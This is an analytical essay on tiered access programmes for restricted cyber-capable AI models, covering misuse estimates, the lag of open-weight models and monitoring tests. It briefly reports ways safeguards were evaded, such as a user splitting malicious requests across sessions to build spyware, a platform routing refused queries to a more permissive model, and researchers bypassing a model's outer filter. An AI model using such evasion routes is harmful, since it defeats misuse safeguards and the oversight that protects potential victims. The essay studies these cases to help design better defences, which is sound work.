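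This method requires few resources, but it has gaps. A dishonest customer can refuse to hand over the log, which is suspicious but doesn't show what the customer did. The method also can't recover requests that the system never recorded. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service with zero data retention to hide its content, and its customers kept reaching Claude through such services after the ban. A developer has good reason to insist on holding the log itself when an intermediary serves unknown users.

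**Expiry and re-approval** remove access from people who no longer need it. If people change jobs at random times and nobody removes them, a yearly deadline leaves them with access for six months on average, and a quarterly one for about six weeks. At ten minutes a person, re-approving a team of 75 takes 12.5 hours a year if done annually, or 50 hours if done quarterly. The main risk is that a manager will renew the whole list without reading it. Making removal the default helps, because a manager then has to name each person who stays and what they are working on. Contractors' access should end with their contract, without waiting for the next review.

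Expiry doesn't stop someone from misusing access during a current project, as the contractor's employee in the Mythos case reportedly did. Second-person approval might stop that person, but not two colleagues who collude. These remedies are practical for an organisation with Specialized Access, where at most 25 people can use the model to attack critical infrastructure and each mistake could do great damage. Most of them are impossible for a volunteer who maintains open-source software and has no employer, administrator or second person. With such users, the model's developer has to rely on its own monitoring and on what the model still refuses to do.

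## Judging whether tiered access reduces misuse

A trusted access programme reduces misuse if fewer harmful acts occur than would have occurred under another policy. The developer could have given everyone the access that approved users get, or given the model to nobody outside the company. The developer adopts only one of these three policies, so anyone judging the programme has to estimate how much misuse would have occurred under the other two.

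### Why the usual counts mislead

Developers mostly publish counts of bans, refusals and approved users, because these are easy to collect. None of them measures prevented harm.

Bans can rise because monitoring has improved or because there are more attackers. Anthropic studied 832 banned accounts, but these don't show how many attackers the company missed.

The number of refusals doesn't measure how many attackers a model stopped. One attacker who tries 200 versions of a question can add 200 refusals to the total, and so can 200 defenders whom the model blocks by mistake. A refused user may also finish the work anyway. Anthropic describes an Iranian user whose plainly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten. A count of refusals would make this case look like a success, but the safeguards worked less well when the user split the work into small tasks across later sessions,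 and the user still built a spying program for Windows.

The number of approved users shows both how many defenders a programme reaches and how many people could misuse their access, so a rise is good or bad depending on who the new users are.

### A formula for prevented misuse

A rough estimate needs three quantities:

*misuse prevented = N × s × (1 − d)*

*N* is the number of attempts at misuse that need the restricted capability, *s* is the share that the programme stops, and *d* is the share of the stopped attempts that go ahead with another tool. Suppose there are 40 attempts, the programme stops 75% of them, and half of those 30 go ahead with another tool. The programme then prevents 40 × 0.75 × (1 − 0.5) = 15 attempts.

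The same invented numbers allow a comparison of all three policies.

| Policy | Use the restricted model | Use another tool | Give up | Attempts that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Tiered access | 10 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Open to nobody | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Tiered access prevents 15 attempts compared with opening the model to all, but allows five more than withholding it. Those five extra attempts are the tradeoff for whatever defenders achieve with the model. If every stopped attacker could switch to an equally good tool, all three rows would end in 40, and the policy would affect only the defenders.

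*N*, the number of attempted attacks that need the restricted model, is probably much smaller than the number of AI-assisted attacks. Anthropic reports that none of the hacking operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing, and generally available models helped them work faster and against more targets. Restricting access to the best exploit-writing model would not prevent these attacks. It could still be worthwhile if the few attempts that need such a model would do unusually severe damage.

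The share of attempts stopped, *s*, has to cover the whole programme. In the earlier example, the application checks stopped 16 of 20 malicious applicants, but some of those 16 might then rent or steal an account. Attempts that the developer catches too late shouldn't count as stopped either. Anthropic banned a consultant in Mali who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but by then the system ran on the customer's own computers with a different model, so the ban did not affect it.

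Displacement, *d*, is the hardest of the three to observe, because the developer usually can't track people who leave. Anthropic's report gives a few examples. After Anthropic banned the biology platform in May, the platform's operator added an automated test to check that questions Claude would normally reject went to a more permissive model instead. Zhipu also switched from Fable to less guarded models.

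Attackers who move to another tool may do less harm with it. Classifiers limited the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. If the substitute tool does a fraction *r* of the harm, the last term of the formula becomes (1 − *dr*). With *r* at one half, the example gives 40 × 0.75 × 0.75, or the equivalent of 22.5 attempts prevented. A restriction can therefore be useful even when most attackers can switch to another tool, as long as that tool is clearly worse.

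### How fast public models catch up

The models that people could use if they were refused access improve every few months. Open-weight models matter most among these because nobody controls who uses them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
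| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Several | Several | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months |

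The first three rows come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need an expert. It also ran the models on simulated corporate networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The best-known range has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence on the lag because it has fewer of them. The fourth row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

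The last row matters most for access programmes, because Mythos 5 is a restricted model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Kimi the first open-weight model to reach this level. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the full attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, where Mythos 5 came close but failed. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be chance, so the result is best read as a tie. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42.

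Five months earlier, a joint British and American assessment gave the best Chinese model at the time, Kimi K3, an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The July and December tests differ, so the scores don't show exactly how much Kimi K3's successor improved on it. But a developer should not rely on a large measured gap lasting for long.

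The longer open-weight models lag behind the restricted model, the more misuse the programme prevents. Suppose that ten attempts a month need the restricted capability, that the programme stops 75% of them, and that half of those stopped move elsewhere until an open-weight model catches up. A four-month lead then prevents 15 attempts, a seven-month lead about 26 and a ten-month lead about 38. Once the open model is as good and as easy to use, nearly all the stopped attempts move elsewhere and the restriction prevents almost no further misuse. If the open model is nearly as good and only 80% of the stopped attempts move, the programme prevents six of every 40 attempts instead of 15.

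Equal test scores may overstate how interchangeable two models are. AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders, and the institute warns that success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended network. Attackers also need the hardware or a hosting company to run a very large model. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models in its July tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

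These lags apply only to cybersecurity, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions from them about other skills. In biology, restricting the model is only one of several barriers. An open model could replace the restricted model's advice, but an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. An open model that catches up on a biology test may therefore add less to real-world harm than one that catches up on a cybersecurity test.

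### Which models appear in known misuse

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of misuse, from hacking and fraud to weapons development, over roughly nine months. No case involved a Mythos model. In all but one, the users had Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which are generally available. The exception was a case of illicit copying, apparently Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable, which is also generally available.

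This is weak evidence that the restrictions work, because Mythos had so few users. Those users also had the model for only about half the period, since Anthropic first gave outsiders Mythos Preview in April. The report describes selected notable cases, not all the misuse Anthropic found.

Even a complete record that shows no misuse can't rule it out. If a monitor that would catch a share *c* of offenders detects none among *n* approved users, the true rate of offenders could still plausibly be as high as 3/(*nc*), the usual 95% upper limit when a count is zero. Suppose a programme has 2,000 users. With a perfect monitor, the limit is 0.15%, or three people. If the monitor catches only 30% of offenders, the limit is 0.5%, or ten people, who could do a great deal of damage with a model that is unusually good at writing exploits.

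Access controls can fail without any recorded misuse. The outsiders in the Mythos Preview case, for example, reportedly kept to harmless tasks, so they don't appear among the report's cases of misuse.

National totals of cyberattacks don't help much in judging whether tiered access reduces misuse. In late October 2026, security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws, including one known as PHP2Shell, that people called it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also describes a growing effort behind the scenes to patch the internet. A jump in disclosed flaws can come from attackers or from defenders finding old mistakes, so it doesn't show whether an access programme succeeded.

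### Stamos's objection

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, has argued that restrictions achieve little when similar models are public. In June 2026, he organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, as summarised in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

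Stamos told Hendrix (2026), in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that Amazon's researchers had got past Fable's outer filter but, as far as he knew, had only made it do things that other public models, including Chinese ones, could already do. He thought the turning point had come in 2025, when models such as Opus 4.5 became better than most people at finding flaws. Since then, someone with a little security knowledge could take an obscure open-source program, find perhaps ten flaws and turn one or two of them into working attacks. Withdrawing Fable did not change that, but it took a promising tool away from hospitals and utilities.

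R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results from older open-weight models within weeks of the Mythos announcement. It concludes that Anthropic had contained a model but not the capability. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made a similar case in late June. Results like the two firms' need careful reading, because confirming a flaw that somebody has already announced is much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

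Stamos objected more narrowly to a sudden ban without a written standard, and he spoke well of Project Glasswing, which is itself a restricted programme. He also agreed that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws and was especially good at writing working exploits. But he overstated how freely other models help. He said GPT-5.5 would do such work without refusing, whereas in OpenAI's demonstration the default GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit.

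The strongest reply is that a lead of a few months is valuable even if it is certain to end. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. On this view, the restriction only needs to last long enough for people to fix the most dangerous flaws. Glasswing members had Mythos Preview for about seven months before anyone could download a model comparable to its successor.

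In June, Stamos was probably right about Fable, since the disputed abilities were already public. His argument was weaker for Mythos, because public models were still well behind at writing exploits. By December it also applied to Mythos 5, but it does not yet apply to everything the best closed models can do. Two newer OpenAI models had completed AISI's hardest range, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could complete. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's closed ones during 2027.

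Each capability restriction should have a review date. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, keeping honest users out of the older restricted model hinders defenders and stops few attackers. The developer could then move that model to a lower tier and keep the strict checks for newer ones, which would also give reviewers more time for the most important access applications.

### What defenders gained

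The reply to Stamos depends on defenders using their lead well. Anthropic reported on 22 May, about six weeks after Glasswing began, that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

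The Firefox comparison is the most useful of these figures because it suggests how much the restricted model added to what a generally available one could do. It isn't a controlled experiment, since the two versions of Firefox had different code and Mozilla's staff had gained experience in between. The partners' total is harder to interpret because Anthropic reasonably did not publish the individual flaws, which attackers could use, and gave no total for how many the partners had fixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that the company was asking the public to trust it. He also rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, a view that is hard to reconcile with the Firefox result.

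The evidence is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Outside security firms check many of the findings. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real flaws, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the dashboard's figures from May, so readers can see how the work progressed.

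| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, but the number without one almost tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The true number of patches is higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. About 3,200 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. The figures cover flaws found by several Claude models, not only Mythos.

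Open-source security is now limited by how quickly flaws are fixed rather than how quickly they are found. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow its reporting. Users are also protected only once they install the patch. The months of preparation time are worth much less if most of the reported flaws are still there when the open-weight models arrive, and most were still there in November.

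Companies can patch flaws faster when they fix their own code. In three weeks, Claude Security customers used the generally available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. That was more than 20 times the number of open-source patches known at the time, though the two groups of flaws may differ in severity.

Independent researchers could not apply for a Mythos model until 6 October, six months after the first Glasswing members got one. The delay probably did little to hold back volunteers who maintain open-source software, because they already had more reports than they could handle. It probably did more to hold back medium-sized companies that had engineers ready to fix flaws but no place in Glasswing. They could use Opus 4.7, but the Firefox result suggests that they would have missed many flaws that Mythos could find. Nobody has measured how many of those flaws attackers later used.

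The programme had a clear benefit over giving the model to nobody, because partners used it to find and fix flaws. Opening it to all would have given defenders outside the programme access several months earlier, but it would also have let attackers use Mythos against thousands of unpatched flaws. The benefit of keeping it from attackers probably outweighed the harm of delaying those defenders in the first months, when attackers could have exploited flaws before anyone who needed weeks to produce a patch could fix them. That benefit shrinks as patches arrive and public models improve.

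### Evidence from other dangerous goods

Sellers of other dangerous goods have checked their customers for decades, and researchers have tested some of those checks.

Companies that make DNA to order can screen both the sequence and the customer. In a study reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this screening with the FBI's approval. They ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The pieces were harmless by themselves and legal to sell. The test measured whether screening stopped an order, so it is good evidence about *s* in the formula, at least for this kind of buyer. It doesn't show how many real attackers place such orders or what they would do after a refusal.

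The result suggests that AI developers can't assume their checks work just because they rarely hear of a failure. One careful company also isn't enough, because a buyer rejected by two companies can go to the other 36, just as a user rejected by one AI developer can apply to another.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has run similar tests on licences for radioactive material. In 2007 its investigators invented a company and got a licence from the federal regulator within 28 days. They withdrew a second application, to the state of Maryland, after learning that officials there planned to visit the site. The federal regulator then tightened its checks, but in a later test, reported in 2016, one of three invented companies still got a licence. Three applications are too few to estimate a pass rate, but the tests showed that a fake company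 could still pass the checks and that a planned site visit could deter one. A video call or an unannounced visit to a Red Team applicant could have the same effect.

Handgun licensing provides direct evidence on harm. In 1995 Connecticut began requiring a permit, with a background check and safety training, to buy a handgun. Missouri abolished its permit requirement in 2007. A 2020 study by Alexander McCourt and colleagues compared each state with a weighted mix of other states that had similar trends before the change. They estimated that Connecticut's law reduced gun homicides by 28% and gun suicides by 33%, and that Missouri's repeal raised gun homicides by 47% and gun suicides by about 23%. They found no such benefit in two other states that required background checks at the point of sale but no permit.

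An earlier study of Connecticut estimated that gun homicides fell 40% over the first ten years and found no matching fall in killings by other means, which makes a general decline in violence a less likely explanation. The gap between 28% and 40% also shows how heavily such estimates depend on the years and comparison states used.

The gun studies suggest that licensing can reduce harm even though determined criminals can get guns illegally, and that a thorough check before purchase may achieve more than a quick one at the till. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI. Many people who misuse a handgun act on impulse, so a delay can prevent the act, while a ransomware group plans for weeks and can download another model. Researchers could measure the effect of the gun laws because gun deaths are common and well recorded, but serious misuse of a restricted AI model is rare, and often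 nobody outside the developer can tell which model an attacker used.

### Studies that could settle more

AI developers could measure each part of the formula separately, which is easier than measuring prevented harm directly.

A developer could use **authorised test applicants** to measure how many false applications succeed. As in the shell-company experiment, an outside team would submit invented applications with the developer's written permission but without the reviewers' knowledge. If 10 of 50 passed, the estimated pass rate would be 20%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 33%, which is precise enough to tell a strong check from a weak one. The developer would need to cancel each approval immediately so that the test does not give anyone a working account.

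A developer could test its monitoring by planting misuse on the accounts of customers who consent to it. An approved company could agree to have one of its testers act like a malicious insider, for instance by attacking a network that the developer owns but has labelled as somebody else's. The analysts who review flags would not know the date. If they caught 18 of 30 planted attacks, the detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 75%. The time to detection matters as much, since some of the attacks in Anthropic's report took only three hours. These exercises can test only the kinds of misuse that somebody thought of, so real attackers will probably evade detection more often than the testers do.

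A developer could stagger releases to measure how early access affects defenders. Suppose 200 companies qualify for a tier but reviewers can admit only half this quarter. If the developer chose the first 100 by lottery, it could later compare how many serious flaws each group had fixed and how long the fixes took. Anthropic already has a queue for Red Team Access, so a lottery among equally urgent applicants could delay only those who are already waiting. Companies dealing with an intrusion should be admitted first.

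The developer would learn much less about misuse from a lottery, because misuse is too rare. In the earlier example, about four malicious users passed the checks. When the expected number is four, chance alone will produce eight or more about one time in 20. A programme could therefore double its number of attackers, and one year's figures would not be enough to prove it.

Developers can also look for evidence of displacement after the release of a strong open-weight model. If attackers see the model as a substitute, suspicious applications and attempts to steal approved accounts should fall in the weeks after its weights come out. A developer with good records could check this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026. A fall would suggest high displacement, although the developer would have to rule out other causes, such as a recent change to its own checks.

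**Shared incident counts** would make programmes comparable. For each tier, a developer could publish:

- how many people applied, how many it approved, and for how many months they had access
- how many accounts it flagged, and how many turned out to be misused
- whether the developer or an outsider noticed each case first
- how long the misuse had gone on, and whether the user was an impostor, a thief or an insider

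Developers would first have to report how many users had access as well as how many misused it, because five cases among 500 users are a much worse result than five among 50,000. They would also have to count cases in the same way, and an independent body would have to check the figures. Otherwise, a company that looks harder for misuse will appear to have more of it.

Evaluators can estimate how many cases of misuse went unnoticed by comparing who found the known ones. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 30 cases, outside researchers independently find ten, and six cases are on both lists. The monitoring caught six of the researchers' ten, so its detection rate is about 60%. The true total is then about 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50, of which about 16 went unnoticed. If the developer and the researchers tend to find the same careless attackers, the true total is higher.

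Sharing misuse records matters because a single company often sees only part of an operation. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps. Claude wrote messages for the fake users, a second company's model suggested replies for hired workers, and another model made the pictures. Each developer, looking only at its own records, might have counted a small case or none. Developers would also need to share records to learn whether a user one of them had banned had stopped or had moved to another company's model.
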